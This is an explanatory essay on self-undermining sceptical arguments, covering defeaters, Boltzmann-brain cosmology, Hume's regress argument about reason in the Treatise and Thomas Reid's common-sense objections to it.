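# Do self-undermining sceptical arguments discredit the sciences?

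## What does it mean for a sceptical argument to undermine itself?

An argument undermines itself if accepting its conclusion removes the reason for accepting the argument. The best-known examples are sceptical arguments, which conclude that people know far less than they suppose, or nothing at all. Some scientific theories about how minds work, how they evolved or what the universe contains seem to imply that nobody should trust the observations and reasoning behind them. Thomas Reid made this complaint about David Hume, who had hoped to found all the sciences on a science of human nature. Philosophers and physicists have since made it about theories in evolution, psychology and cosmology. A similar question arises about arguments that nobody can verify (establish by proof, test or inspection) that an AI system has some property such as safe behaviour.

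Suppose the author of a handbook of trees writes on the last page that nobody checked any statement in the book. If a reader who has only the book to go on believes this note, as she believed everything before it, she loses her reason to believe anything in the book, including the note itself. This doesn't make the note false. Perhaps nobody did check the book, and the entry on larches, for example, may still be accurate.

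### Self-refuting, self-undermining and merely unwelcome

A self-refuting claim has a worse fault, because it would be false if it were true or if someone asserted it. Philosophy Now's *Theories That Refute Themselves* points out that if "nothing is true" were true, it could not be true. "I am asserting nothing" may be true of a silent person but becomes false when she says it. *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* gives an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's classification of such cases: "John knows that John knows nothing" cannot be true, however anyone presents it. "John knows nothing" contains no contradiction and might be true. But if John argued for it from things he took himself to know, his argument would undermine itself.

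A sceptical argument undermines itself only if accepting its conclusion removes something the argument used. Suppose an auditor finds from a firm's ledgers that the firm is bankrupt. The finding is unwelcome to the owners, but it gives no reason to doubt the ledgers. If she found, from the ledgers alone, that the bookkeeper makes up the entries, her finding would undermine itself, because she relied on those entries. Showing that a theory would be bad for science or for morale therefore doesn't show that it undermines itself.

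In *The Self-Effacement Gambit*, Woods defines a stricter version of the idea, called "self-effacement". An argument is self-effacing when we have enough support for its premises, but changing our beliefs as its conclusion directs would undermine our support for at least one of them. Woods thinks it is irrational to change one's mind because of such an argument, because a person who did so would later have to explain the change by citing reasons she no longer has.

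Woods also distinguishes these arguments from *reductio ad absurdum*, a similar-looking form of argument in which someone supposes a claim, derives a contradiction and rejects the claim. A person who argues by reductio relies only on the fact that a contradiction follows from the claim, not on the claim itself, so she can still rely on that fact after rejecting the claim.

### Faculties, defeaters and the reach of a doubt

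A faculty is a basic capacity for forming beliefs, such as perception, memory or reasoning. Discovering that a faculty has gone wrong gives a person an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop trusting the source of a belief but not itself a reason to think the belief false. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a factory visitor who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line and believes that they are red. The superintendent then tells him that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer much evidence that they are. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it.

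Defeat differs from forgetting. McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* describes the original ground for a belief as still present but no longer justifying the belief. The widgets, for example, still look red, but their appearance no longer justifies believing that they are red.

Doubts also differ in reach. A local doubt concerns one faculty, or one use of it, while we go on trusting others. In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Rinard imagines Candace, who works carefully through a long proof. At the end she no longer has the steps in mind, only an apparent memory of going through them. She then learns that she has taken a drug that often produces false memories. Rinard thinks Candace should suspend judgement on the result, even if her proof was perfect. But Candace can still turn to a friend who watched her work.

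A global doubt concerns all our faculties at once, so it leaves no other faculty to check them with. Sceptics usually reach it by generalising. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Skepticism* explains that they begin with principles that seem implicit in how we ordinarily judge whether someone has reason to believe something, and then apply those principles universally. For example, most people would agree not to rely on a gauge that they could not tell from a broken one. The sceptic asks why we should hold perception as a whole to a lower standard.

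### Four claims that cannot all be true

Let T be a theory and F a faculty. The trouble with self-undermining theories comes from four claims, each of which can look reasonable by itself:

1. We have good reason to believe T.
2. That reason comes only from F.
3. Good reason to believe T is good reason to distrust F.
4. A source we have good reason to distrust gives no good reason for belief.

Suppose all four hold. By (1), we have good reason to believe T, and by (3), this gives us good reason to distrust F. Then, by (4), F gives us no good reason to believe anything, including T. But by (2), our reason for T came only from F. So we have no good reason to believe T, which contradicts (1).

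The contradiction does not prove that T is false, because all four claims are about our reasons, not about whether T is true. It also does not prove which claim is wrong, since any three of them together imply that the fourth is wrong.

Anyone who accepts an argument accepts its premises and conclusion together, and here that means accepting "T, and I have no justification for T". Someone might object that there is no contradiction because the two verdicts hold at different times: we had a reason for T, used it, and then lost it. Woods replies that this confuses the order in which a proof appears on paper with the way people revise their beliefs.

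### What each response gives up

Giving up T means giving up (1), and it can take a milder or a harsher form. The usual example comes from cosmology. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious lump of matter, with false memories, that is assembled by random fluctuations. Some cosmological theories imply that over the whole of time such brains far outnumber ordinary observers. Someone who believes one of these theories should then suspect that they are such a brain themselves, and that the astronomical observations they remember never took place. Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), recommends giving such theories a probability of zero or very near it before looking at the evidence, and he is content to defend this on pragmatic grounds. *Realism about the external world* (2026) sets out a harsher argument: science assumes that rational reasoning is possible, so a model that undermines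 this assumption must be false. That goes well beyond the four claims. It would be unfortunate to live in a universe where nobody could know anything, but that is no evidence that we don't live in one.

Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, gives a less demanding way to get rid of (1), which does not require declaring the self-undermining theory impossible. He separates the primary evidence for a theory, such as observations, from the proximal evidence, mostly the records and testimony through which we know of those observations. If the self-undermining theory is right, the records are probably misleading. Wallace concludes that the apparent evidence never supported the theory.

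A defender of T can instead give up (2) and look for support outside F, just as the reader of the tree handbook can telephone the publisher. Woods notes that the natural arguments against a principle of logic often use that principle, and that a logician can usually rebuild them on different principles, though this makes them more complex. When the doubt is global, the defender cannot look outside F, because F includes every faculty that might have supplied the other support.

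T may also fail to discredit F, or at least the part of F that matters, in which case (3) is false. Chen, in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), considers a hypothesis on which our surroundings are a random fluctuation that contains 500 years of normal history. If this were so, the Middle Ages were nothing like what historians believe, but the experiments that led physicists to the hypothesis happened within the 500 years, as reported. The hypothesis therefore discredits records of the remote past but not the records that support it.

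In *Emergent spacetime and empirical (in)coherence* (2012), Huggett and Wüthrich call a theory empirically incoherent when its truth would undermine our empirical justification for believing it. They ask whether this applies to theories of quantum gravity that have no space or time at the fundamental level. Every observation is of something at some place and time, so if there are no places or times, it seems that nobody has observed anything. They propose deriving space and time from whatever the theory does contain, so that the observations can be what physicists took them for. The theory's defenders have to produce that derivation.

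Claim (4) looks the safest of the set. Someone who learns that a clock displays random times should not be confident that it is 8:17 because the clock shows 8:17. Elga (2025) gives this example in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, but he thinks that a faculty's output can be good evidence that the faculty is faulty. He imagines someone who swallows what she thinks is an aspirin, then looks at the bottle and seems to read that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If she took the drug, she cannot trust her reading of the label, which was her reason for thinking that she took it.

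Elga answers with probabilities. If she was certain beforehand that the label was accurate, that her eyes fail only under a hallucinogen, and that Labelscramble was the only hallucinogen around, then she could not seem to read that label without having taken Labelscramble. Given that experience, the probability that she took it is 1, so she should be sure that she did. Her reason depends on how likely the experience was with the drug and without it, not on her being able to read labels.

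With different background beliefs, she should reach a different conclusion. If she began by suspecting a large number k of equally likely problems (another drug, a random label, failing eyes), and each was about equally likely to produce that experience, each ends up with a probability near 1/k. She should then believe that something is wrong without knowing what. If Labelscramble makes people see random strings of 100 characters, which are nearly always gibberish, seeing a legible label is strong evidence that she did not take it. She does not swing back and forth between trusting and distrusting her eyes in any of these versions.

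Elga's example shows that (4) has exceptions, but it is less clear how far the example helps with larger doubts. The woman already knows a good deal that she did not learn from the label, so one could equally say that she gives up (2). Elga extends the treatment to Boltzmann brains, where the doubt covers all of a person's memories. His treatment of that case depends mainly on the probabilities the person assigns before getting any evidence, and he grants that it is a vexed question what these should be.

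The remaining option is to suspend judgement on T, on F and on whatever F supports. Doing this with a doubtful gauge gives up little, but doing it with memory or reasoning gives up nearly everything, and Rinard argues that it is not even consistent. She imagines a person who concludes, by a long argument, that he ought to suspend judgement about scepticism, including whether long arguments can justify anything. He then believes that he ought to suspend judgement, while withholding judgement on whether that belief is rational. If he also withholds judgement on whether he ought to suspend judgement, he no longer has a reason to do so, and when he sees his hands he has no reason to resist believing in them. In *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism*, Janvid objects that rationality and justification are different, and that Rinard never shows what is wrong with the sceptic's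 own premises. Rinard admits the second point, and says that she did not set out to find the flaw.

### Resting on a theory and drawing on a science

When a theory fails, how much of a science fails with it depends on how the two are related. Scientists may have no warrant for their results unless the theory holds. Or the theory may use the science's results as evidence.

Suppose that every distance on a country's maps is ultimately based on the length of one metal rod, and that surveyors trust the maps because they believe the rod has kept its length. If they lose their reason for believing this, they also lose their reason for trusting any distance on the maps. Many of the distances may be right, but nobody has reason to say which. Now suppose that a historian uses the same maps to argue that ancient road-builders measured in a certain unit. If his argument fails, the maps are still as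 reliable as before.

The second relation gives the same protection when the theory fails by undermining itself. Suppose the historian concludes, from the maps alone, that the surveyors were too careless for their maps to be trusted. His theory has then discredited its only evidence and loses its support. But the theory was also the only reason anyone had for distrusting the maps, so that reason is lost too. Similarly, an astronomer who rejects a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains need not stop trusting what she observes through her telescope.

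She need not, but she might have to. Separate evidence, such as a surveyor's diary, could count against the maps. And if all the historian's steps were good, his absurd result is a sign that something was wrong with the maps to begin with. Woods makes a similar point by distinguishing a self-effacing argument from a self-effacing theory. We cannot rationally act on the argument, but a body of beliefs that supports such an argument against itself has a defect. A critic can cite that defect in a further argument that does not undermine itself.

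Whether we can take that critic seriously depends, again, on whether our reasoning relies on the beliefs being rejected. Scientists and philosophers compare theories by weighing their merits, and Woods points out that this takes logic and some arithmetic. Anyone who rejected all of logic and mathematics would have no method left for comparing theories, whereas someone who rejected all her moral beliefs could still compare them much as before. Woods therefore gives morality less protection than logic.

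If a science rests on a theory, undermining the theory damages the science only to the extent that the science depends on it. A science may have other justification than the foundation a philosopher offers it, just as people measured land long before anyone kept a standard rod. The dependence can also run both ways. Hume's science of human nature drew on observation, and he meant every other science to rest on it.

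## How did Hume's science of human nature come to doubt itself?

In the *Introduction* to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that every science depends on human nature, because people judge its results with their own faculties. This dependence is clearest for logic, which explains how we reason, and for morals, criticism and politics, which concern our sentiments and our life in society. But Hume thinks it also holds for mathematics, physics and natural religion (theology without revelation). He expects that we could improve all these sciences if we understood how our ideas and reasoning work, though nobody can tell by how much. He therefore wants to study human nature first, and calls this study the only secure foundation for the other sciences.

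The science of man needs a foundation too, and Hume thinks that only experience and observation can provide one. We know as little about the essence of the mind as about that of physical bodies, so we have to find out what the mind can do by seeing how it behaves in different circumstances. Hume wants to explain as many effects as possible from the fewest causes, but he rejects any hypothesis that claims to reveal the mind's ultimate qualities. He admits a difficulty that physicists don't have. A person who puts himself in a situation to see how his mind reacts will disturb the reaction by watching for it. Students of human nature must instead collect their experiments from ordinary life, by observing people in company, in business and at their pleasures. Hume hopes that the resulting science will be as certain as any other, and more useful.

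### From one correction to endless corrections

People who observe human reasoning soon notice that it goes wrong. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, Hume begins with mathematics, where people make mistakes even though the rules are infallible. He argues that when we reach a result, we should therefore consider how often our reasoning has been right before, and treat reason as a cause that usually produces truth but sometimes fails to. Even a proof then gives us only a probability. A mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, and still more so when his friends and then other scholars approve it. Merchants set out their accounts in a way that helps to expose errors, rather than relying on their accountant's skill alone.

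Hume thinks this is true even of very simple sums. A long addition is made up of additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be certain too, yet nobody is completely certain of a long total. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, finds this step less straightforward than the first, because we might see some truths immediately, without any calculation that could go wrong. But he accepts the point about calculations, and gives the example of someone who has solved 95% of past quadratic equations correctly and will lose $1,000 if she gets the next one wrong. She should be willing to pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake.

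The trouble starts when Hume applies the same correction to the correction. In Millican's example, the judgements would run as follows:

1. The positive solution of the equation is 16.
2. I am right about 95% of the time when I solve equations like this.
3. I am reliable to some degree when I make estimates like the one in (2).
4. I am reliable to some degree when I make estimates like the one in (3).

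Hume holds that reason requires an endless series of these judgements, and that each new one must weaken the first. Even a favourable judgement does this, because it is itself only probable. He argues that no finite quantity can survive endless reductions, however small. A person who followed reason alone would therefore end with "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

Millican explains that Hume tends to measure evidence by subtracting the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones and dividing by the total. A record of 95 successes and 5 failures scores 0.9, and a record of 50 and 50 scores 0. Zero means having no more reason to believe something than to disbelieve it, which we would now usually write as a probability of 0.5. She would therefore not become sure that 16 is the wrong solution.

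### Why belief survives

Hume says that nobody, himself included, has ever sincerely and constantly doubted everything in this way, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. He thinks the sceptical reasoning fails to destroy our beliefs because of the effort it takes. After the first one or two corrections, the mind is strained and the ideas become faint, so further corrections hardly affect what we believe, even though they follow the same principles as the first. He compares this to a tragedy in which the poet makes the heroes witty in their misfortunes. The audience has to work to follow the wit, and so feels little for the heroes.

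Hume then uses the survival of belief as evidence in his science of man. In his theory, believing something means conceiving it in an especially lively or forceful way, and custom produces this liveliness. If belief were purely a matter of thought, he argues, the endless corrections would destroy it. But a reader can go through the argument, find no error in it, and still believe as much as before. Hume concludes that belief belongs more to the feeling part of our nature than to the thinking part.

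This inference works only if the regress is a good argument. Millican makes this point about Donald Ainslie's interpretation, on which Hume is attacking the idea that our judgement supervises our other faculties. If reason required us to give up every belief, our keeping them would show that reason doesn't control what we believe. But if the regress contains a mistake, a perfectly rational person would keep her beliefs too, and we can't infer anything about what belief is from Hume's observation that we keep ours.

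### Do the numbers run down to nothing?

Suppose each correction leaves nine-tenths of the previous probability. After ten corrections, about 0.35 of the original probability remains; after twenty, about 0.12; and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Hume would be right if reason required a series of reductions like this one.

But endless reductions need not destroy a belief. If the successive corrections are factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, their product never falls below 0.89. W. V. Quine made this kind of objection. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, call it beside the point because it requires corrections that get ever closer to 1, and they think Hume had no such special case in mind. But the objection does refute what Hume wrote, since he claimed that the reductions would destroy any belief, "however small" each reduction was.

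It is also unclear why there should be any reduction, since being unsure about an estimate is different from having reason to think it too high. Suppose I put my reliability at 0.9 but think it could equally well be 0.85 or 0.95. The average is still 0.9. Insuring $1,000 against my mistake would be worth $150 to me at 0.85 and $50 at 0.95, so I should still pay up to $100.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson trace the mistake to a formula. Let A be a result and B the judgement that supports it. Many readers of Hume, both critics and defenders, have assumed that we find the probability of A by multiplying the probability of B by the probability that A is true if B is. This leaves out the cases in which B is false and A is true anyway, as when I overestimate my skill at sums but get this one right. The correct formula includes both:

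P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B)

In their example, A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false. If we are certain of B, the probability of A is 0.9. If B depends on a further judgement C in the same way, and we are certain only of C, the probability of B is 0.9 and that of A falls to 0.86. Doubting C to the same degree lowers the probability of A to 0.844, and after infinitely many doubts it settles at 5/6, or about 0.83. With other starting figures, the doubts raise the probability of A instead. Peijnenburg and Atkinson point out that the effect of each further doubt on A does shrink to nothing.

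The same formula can give Hume the result he wanted, but only with special numbers. If A has a probability of 0.9 when B is true and 0.1 when B is false, and the same holds at every level, then the probability of A falls from 0.9 to 0.82, then to 0.756, and eventually towards 0.5. Similarly, if people whisper a yes-or-no message along a long line and each of them reverses it one time in ten, the last person's answer is almost worthless. But I got the solution 16 from the equation, not through a line of judgements about my reliability. Even if I have misjudged how well I judge my own skill, that does not make 16 likely to be wrong.

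### Reid's criticism

Reid made some of these objections without using probability theory in *Of Reasoning*, part of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He imagines that he has checked a proof in Euclid several times and that everyone else who has examined it agrees with him. A sceptic tells him to allow for two uncertainties, one in the subject and one in the faculty that judges it. But the sceptic has found no faulty step, so his only ground for calling the proof uncertain is that Reid might have made a mistake, which is already the second uncertainty. Reid complains that Hume counts the same uncertainty twice.

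Reid also denies that a favourable check must weaken the judgement it confirms. If we look into a witness's character and find nothing against him, we trust his testimony more, even though our inquiry was fallible. He adds that if an endless series of unfavourable checks could reduce a belief to nothing, an endless series of favourable ones ought to make it infallible, which is no less absurd.

When a check is unfavourable, Reid thinks we should examine the original evidence again, more carefully. Discovering that I was angry or had an interest in the outcome creates a presumption against my judgement, but he thinks presumptions have no force against direct evidence. This goes too far, because Rinard's Candace, who learned that she had taken a drug that produces false memories, should lose confidence in her proof at once, and she may have no chance to go through it again. Reid is more convincing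 about the later checks, since a doubt about how I assessed my anger is only a presumption about a presumption and should matter less than the anger did.

He compares such a series to the ancient puzzle about Achilles, who chases an old man with a head start of a thousand paces. While Achilles covers the thousand, the old man covers five hundred, and while Achilles covers those, the old man covers two hundred and fifty. These stages go on infinitely but add up to only two thousand paces, where Achilles catches him. Infinitely many shrinking doubts may likewise have a finite total, but that total can still be large enough to leave no belief. If my confidence is 0.9 and the doubts reduce it by 0.45, then 0.225 and so on, they remove all of it. The comparison shows only that Hume cannot conclude that endless doubts destroy all belief without saying how large the reductions are.

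Reid's last objection is that no rule of logic requires the series. A sensible person knows before she judges that she is fallible, and in what sort of case she is likely to go wrong, so her first judgement already allows for this. Hume writes as if we discover our fallibility only after judging, and then lower our confidence in the judgement.

All of this concerns mistakes in using our faculties. Reid sees that Hume might instead mean that the faculties could be deceptive even when we use them properly. In that case Hume doesn't need a regress, since the first doubt already ends all reasoning. Reid grants that no argument could remove this doubt, because anyone who argues must take the faculty in question for granted. David Owen observes in *Scepticism with regard to Reason* that Reid, after criticising Hume's arguments harshly, ends by agreeing that we cannot defend reason by reason.

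### What Hume's defenders reply

Despite such objections, Millican finds that most writers on the regress in recent decades think it at least partly defensible. One defence is that stopping would be arbitrary. Fred Wilson, in *Hume's Sceptical Argument Against Reason*, describes a mind that monitors its own inferences and lowers its confidence when it finds that they sometimes fail. This adjustment is itself an inference, so the mind has to treat it the same way. Wilson's reply addresses Reid's claim that nothing requires the series, but it doesn't show that every adjustment must go downwards.

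Peijnenburg and Atkinson report that Owen and Don Garrett answer the arithmetical objection by denying that Hume's "probability" is the quantity mathematicians calculate with, and by taking it to mean something like the force or vivacity of an idea. Owen argues that if the mathematical probability of a statement fell to zero, its denial would become certain, and Hume was not trying to make anyone certain of anything. On Hume's own scale, however, zero means indifference, so this difficulty does not arise. It is also hard to see how force or vivacity could save the argument. Hume himself observes that the force of our beliefs does not in fact fall to nothing. He claims that the rules of logic require it to, but Reid and the arithmetic put that requirement in doubt.

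Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, think it takes much attention to detail to tell whether there is a sceptical problem here at all. Millican works through such details for his equation. He thinks Reid's point that reflection need not lower a probability shows that Hume's argument is incomplete, but not yet that it is wrong. His own objection is that reason does not oblige us to go on reflecting. The woman with $1,000 at stake has a good reason to estimate how often she makes mistakes, and she has a record to estimate it from. To assess that estimate, she would need new information, such as how accurate her earlier estimates of her own reliability were. Even if she had it, it would probably change what she pays for insurance but not her answer to the equation. Millican finds it very hard to imagine any realistic reason to reflect at the next level up.

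He also finds the regress at odds with its starting point. Hume begins by telling us to consult our record of success and failure, but the regress would extinguish the beliefs of even someone whose record was excellent. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), a book full of worked examples. Millican conjectures that Hume had noticed the flaw while trying to apply the argument to cases, which would explain the omission.

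### The dangerous dilemma

In 1739 Hume still relied on the regress. In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book 1 of the *Treatise*, he compares himself to a man who has barely escaped shipwreck and means to sail round the world in the same leaky vessel. The vessel stands for the faculties he must use for the rest of his science. He gives several reasons for distrusting them, most of which are results he believes he has already established about the human mind.

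Hume first considers the imagination, by which he means the capacity to make some ideas livelier than others. Experience shows us what has gone together in the past, habit makes us expect the same in future, and the imagination makes the expected idea lively enough for us to believe it. Without this, Hume says, we could not accept any argument, believe in objects we are not perceiving, or treat our memories as pictures of the past. So memory, the senses and the understanding all depend on a quality that seems trivial and has little to do with reason. This doubt comes directly from his theory of belief. But to show that our beliefs are unreliable, Hume also needs evidence that the imagination leads us into error. The theory alone does not show this, just as a thermometer is not shown to be unreliable by the fact that its reading depends on the expansion of mercury.

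Hume finds a reason for doubt in a conflict between two products of the imagination: our reasoning from causes to effects, and our belief that bodies go on existing when nobody perceives them. Mattey sets out the conflict in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*. The same object can appear in different colours to people in different circumstances, so some of these colours cannot be in the object. Since similar effects have similar causes, Hume infers that all colours and sounds are only perceptions in the mind. He argues that the same must then be true of a body's remaining qualities, which leaves nothing to exist unperceived. This doubt depends on observations about perception, Hume's account of why we believe in bodies, and the theory of ideas, which holds that the mind is directly aware only of its own ideas or impressions.

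Another doubt concerns causes. We want to know what ties a cause to its effect, but Hume believes he has shown that this tie is only a habit of our minds, which pass from the idea of one thing to the idea of what usually follows it. If so, people who look for the tie in the objects either contradict themselves or talk without meaning. This too is a finding of the science of man about where one of our ideas comes from. It is unwelcome to anyone who hoped to discover the ultimate principle behind events, but it doesn't show that our expectations about fire or water are likely to be false.

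Hume then asks how far we should give in to the imagination, and calls the question "a very dangerous dilemma". If we accept every trivial suggestion of the fancy, we will believe absurd things that contradict each other. Mattey's example of such a suggestion is the old belief that nature abhors a vacuum. If we reject all such suggestions and keep only the understanding, meaning the imagination's more general and settled principles, the regress destroys all our beliefs. Our difficulty in taking in remote and elaborate considerations protects us from the regress, but it is one of the trivial features we have just resolved to reject.

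Hume considers escaping his doubts by making it a rule never to accept elaborate reasoning, but he has three objections. The rule would end science and philosophy. It would rely on one quirk of the imagination, and so leave us no ground for refusing the others. It would also contradict itself, because we need elaborate reasoning to arrive at it. He concludes that we can choose only between "a false reason and none at all", and that he does not know what we ought to do. Dinner, backgammon and a few hours with friends cure his despair, and he eventually returns to philosophy because he feels inclined to.

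The second side of the dilemma depends entirely on the regress argument. If Reid and Millican are right about it, we can reject the wilder suggestions of the fancy and keep the understanding without losing every belief. The conflict over bodies would remain. Hume thinks causal reasoning and the belief in bodies are equally natural and necessary, so we could not remove that conflict by giving up something trivial.

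The doubts about the imagination, bodies and causes get their evidence from Hume's science, so they undermine themselves if they discredit the reasoning behind it. The regress relies on much less of that science, little more than the fact that people make mistakes, which merchants already knew. Rejecting Hume's theories of belief and causation therefore wouldn't answer the regress. Someone would have to find the mistake in the regress itself, as Reid tried to do.

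## What did Reid object to in Hume, and how much does his objection prove?

Reid's reply to the regress came out in 1785, but he had already attacked Hume's project in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He finds it comical that the *Treatise* opens with a solemn promise of a complete system of the sciences, founded on human nature, because he thinks Hume's real intention was to show that there is "neither human nature nor science in the world". On Reid's reading, Hume does away with human nature by keeping impressions and ideas but not the mind that was supposed to have them, and does away with science by giving us no reason to trust our senses, our memory or even a proof.

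Reid objects to Hume's conclusions, not to the promise. He begins the *Inquiry* by claiming that knowledge of the mind has an extensive influence on every other science, and that we can get this knowledge only by observation and experiment. Within a few pages he makes several complaints about Hume's conclusions, and some prove much more than others.

### The promise and the result

An author can fail to deliver what he promised without reasoning badly. An engineer who has promised a town a bridge may survey the river bed and report that it won't hold one. If her survey was sound, the town has learned something. Reid gives no evidence that Hume intended a sceptical result from the start, and Hume's despair at the end of Book 1 suggests that he had hoped for something better.

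Hume's account of the mind rests on observation and reasoning. If it gives us good reason to distrust them, it undermines itself, and Hume is in a worse position than the engineer. He cannot then offer the account as established science and also conclude from it that nothing is established. Reid is right about that much, but it doesn't settle whether Hume should give up his account of the mind or only the sceptical conclusion he drew from it.

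If every science rests on the science of man, as Hume claimed, then physics and astronomy fail along with it. But Reid observes that mechanics, astronomy and optics have results that nobody disputes any longer, while the philosophy of mind is still in a very low state. Astronomers evidently reached their results without a settled theory of the mind. This is a good reason to doubt that astronomy rests on such a theory, and so to think that it would survive the collapse of Hume's.

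Reid also jokes that perhaps we shouldn't complain of an author who believes neither in his own existence nor in his reader's, since he can't have meant to disappoint anyone. Yet Hume, he says, must have believed, against his principles, that people would read him and that he would remain the same person long enough to enjoy his reputation. But Hume thought that a person is a bundle of perceptions, and he could consistently expect such a bundle to write a book and become known for it. If he had written instead that there are no persons, publishing it would have been rather like saying "I am asserting nothing".

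### Whether anyone can live by it

Hume admitted that he could accept his own philosophy only when he was alone, and that he stopped believing it in company. Reid says that if Hume's friends thought him a real sceptic, they would have the charity never to leave him alone. He compares Hume with Pyrrho, the Greek philosopher he calls the father of scepticism. According to the ancient stories Reid retells, Pyrrho would not step aside for a cart, a dog or a precipice, and lived to ninety only because his attendants kept him safe. But he once lost his temper with his cook and chased him into the market-place with a roasting spit. Reid thinks Hume lapses in the same way, and can hardly keep up his scepticism for half a dozen pages.

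Hume could agree with nearly all of this. He had already said that nobody sincerely doubts everything for long, and he used this fact as evidence about what belief is. Being unable to give up a belief also doesn't make it true or reasonable. For example, a gambler who has seen ten reds in a row may be unable to shake off the mistaken feeling that black is due.

In the sixth chapter, which Sneath reprints in *The Philosophy of Reid* (1892), Reid also explains why he will not even try to give up his belief in external objects. He says he can no more do so than fly to the moon. Magnus, in *Reid's Defense of Common Sense*, thinks this is a real reason not to try, just as the fact that perpetual motion machines are impossible is a reason not to spend one's life trying to build one. But the argument depends on a claim about what people are able to doubt, and people often get such claims wrong.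 Some have said that nobody could really doubt the existence of God, or Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. A sceptic can reply that Reid, too, merely lacks imagination.

Reid also argues that doubting his senses would be imprudent even if he could do it. He would break his nose against a post, step into a dirty gutter, and after twenty such actions end up in a madhouse. The philosopher Peter Baumann turns this into a decision problem. If there is an external world, people who follow common sense break few noses and sceptics break many. If there is no external world, both groups do equally well. Following common sense is therefore at least as good in both cases and better in one. Magnus objects that nobody knows what would follow from our choices if there were no external world, so we cannot assume that the outcomes would be equal. He also points out that Reid supposes that Nature is deceiving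 him, rather than that there is no external world, and that Reid expects to regret ignoring his senses even then.

Whichever version we prefer, avoiding posts is a reason to act as if there were posts, but not evidence that there are any. A sceptic can therefore say, as Descartes did, that his doubts concern knowledge, not conduct. Reid replies that a man who calls himself a sceptic and still keeps out of harm's way "either acts the hypocrite, or imposes upon himself", meaning that he deceives himself. Magnus finds this more persuasive than the appeal to our inability to doubt, and gives it a modern form. If we measure belief by probabilities in the standard way, what a person believes depends on the risks he would take. Someone who always steps back from the cart therefore assigns a high probability to there being a cart, even if he writes that he doubts it.

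If this is right, few people are practising sceptics about the external world. But it doesn't follow that the rest of us have good grounds for what we believe. A sceptic could admit that he believes in carts like everybody else, and add that neither he nor anybody else can justify that belief. Hume said something close to this about himself.

### Either sophistry or no reason to reason

Reid imagines sensible people who refuse to listen to the sceptic and take it on trust that they exist and that snow is cold. He confesses he doesn't know how a sceptic could answer them. He argues that either the sceptic's reasoning is sophistry and deserves contempt, or there is no truth in our faculties, "and then why should we reason?"

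Someone who calls an argument sophistry would normally have to find the mistake in it. Reid doesn't always think this necessary, and says that Hume's philosophy is justly ridiculous even to people who can't detect its fallacy. He is partly right. A schoolchild who sees a slick proof that 1 equals 2 should be sure that something is wrong with it before she notices the division by zero, because she is far more certain that 1 and 2 are different than she is of each line of the proof. But the sceptic will not accept the comparison, because he disputes whether we are entitled to the same confidence about our senses or memory.

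The other half of the dilemma assumes the sceptic is right that our faculties yield no truth. Reasoning may then be pointless, but this doesn't make the sceptic wrong. Reid's dilemma does show that the sceptic can no longer ask us to believe his conclusion because he has proved it, which is a serious loss for a philosopher who set out to prove something.

The dilemma works only against doubts about our faculties as a whole. Hume's claim that the tie between cause and effect is a habit of our minds might be true, and might follow from good reasoning, without our faculties being worthless in general, so anyone who rejects it has to argue against it in particular. Reid doesn't recommend the sensible people's contempt for philosophy either. He ends the chapter by saying that he has found philosophy a reliable guide in all other matters, and that it would be unreasonable to condemn it without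 a further hearing.

### Philosophy buried in the ruins

These complaints rest on Reid's claim that philosophy grows out of the principles of common sense, as a plant grows from its root, and that common sense needs no support from philosophy. By these principles he means beliefs that irresistibly govern the thought and conduct of all mankind, including philosophers who think they have refuted them. If philosophy could overturn these principles, he says, it would be "buried in their ruins".

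Later in the *Inquiry* Reid gives the example of a mathematician, who proves nothing unless he takes his axioms for granted. A historian or a witness proves nothing unless we assume that memory and the senses can be trusted, and a physicist has to assume that the course of nature is steady. Reid compares reason to a telescope, which helps people with eyes see farther but shows nothing to people without them.

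It is hard to deny that every argument starts somewhere. Reid's warning that philosophy would perish along with common sense also fairly describes Hume's predicament, because Hume himself thought that the understanding, acting alone, destroys every belief, including the ones it started from. But the warning only gives philosophers a strong motive to hope that common sense is right, which is not evidence that it is.

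Reid's objection also doesn't show that philosophers or scientists can never correct a principle that everyone accepts. For a long time nearly everyone believed that the earth stands still. Astronomers gave up this belief because of what they saw and calculated, and they went on trusting their eyes and their arithmetic afterwards. His objection applies only to those who overturn something their own argument relied on and have nothing else to put in its place. Reid therefore needs to show, case by case, that the sceptic's argument uses the principle it attacks.

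### Out of the same shop

He comes closest to doing so in the sixth chapter, in a short dialogue about perception. A sceptic asks why he believes in the external objects he perceives. Reid answers that he didn't manufacture this belief, which came "from the mint of Nature", and that if it is false the fault isn't his. The sceptic replies that reason is the only judge of truth, so we ought to throw off every belief not grounded on reason. Reid then asks why he should believe reason more than perception. Both came "out of the same shop", and if their maker gave him one faulty product, the maker might well have given him another.

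Magnus presents the argument as a choice between trusting all our faculties, none of them, or only some. If we trust them all, seeing a tree is a reason to believe that there is a tree, though other evidence can outweigh it. If we trust none, we have no grounds for believing or doubting anything. If we trust only some, we need to explain how we chose them. The sceptic in Reid's dialogue trusts reason and rejects perception because reason cannot prove that perception is reliable. But perception cannot show that reason is reliable either, so this gives him no ground for preferring reason.

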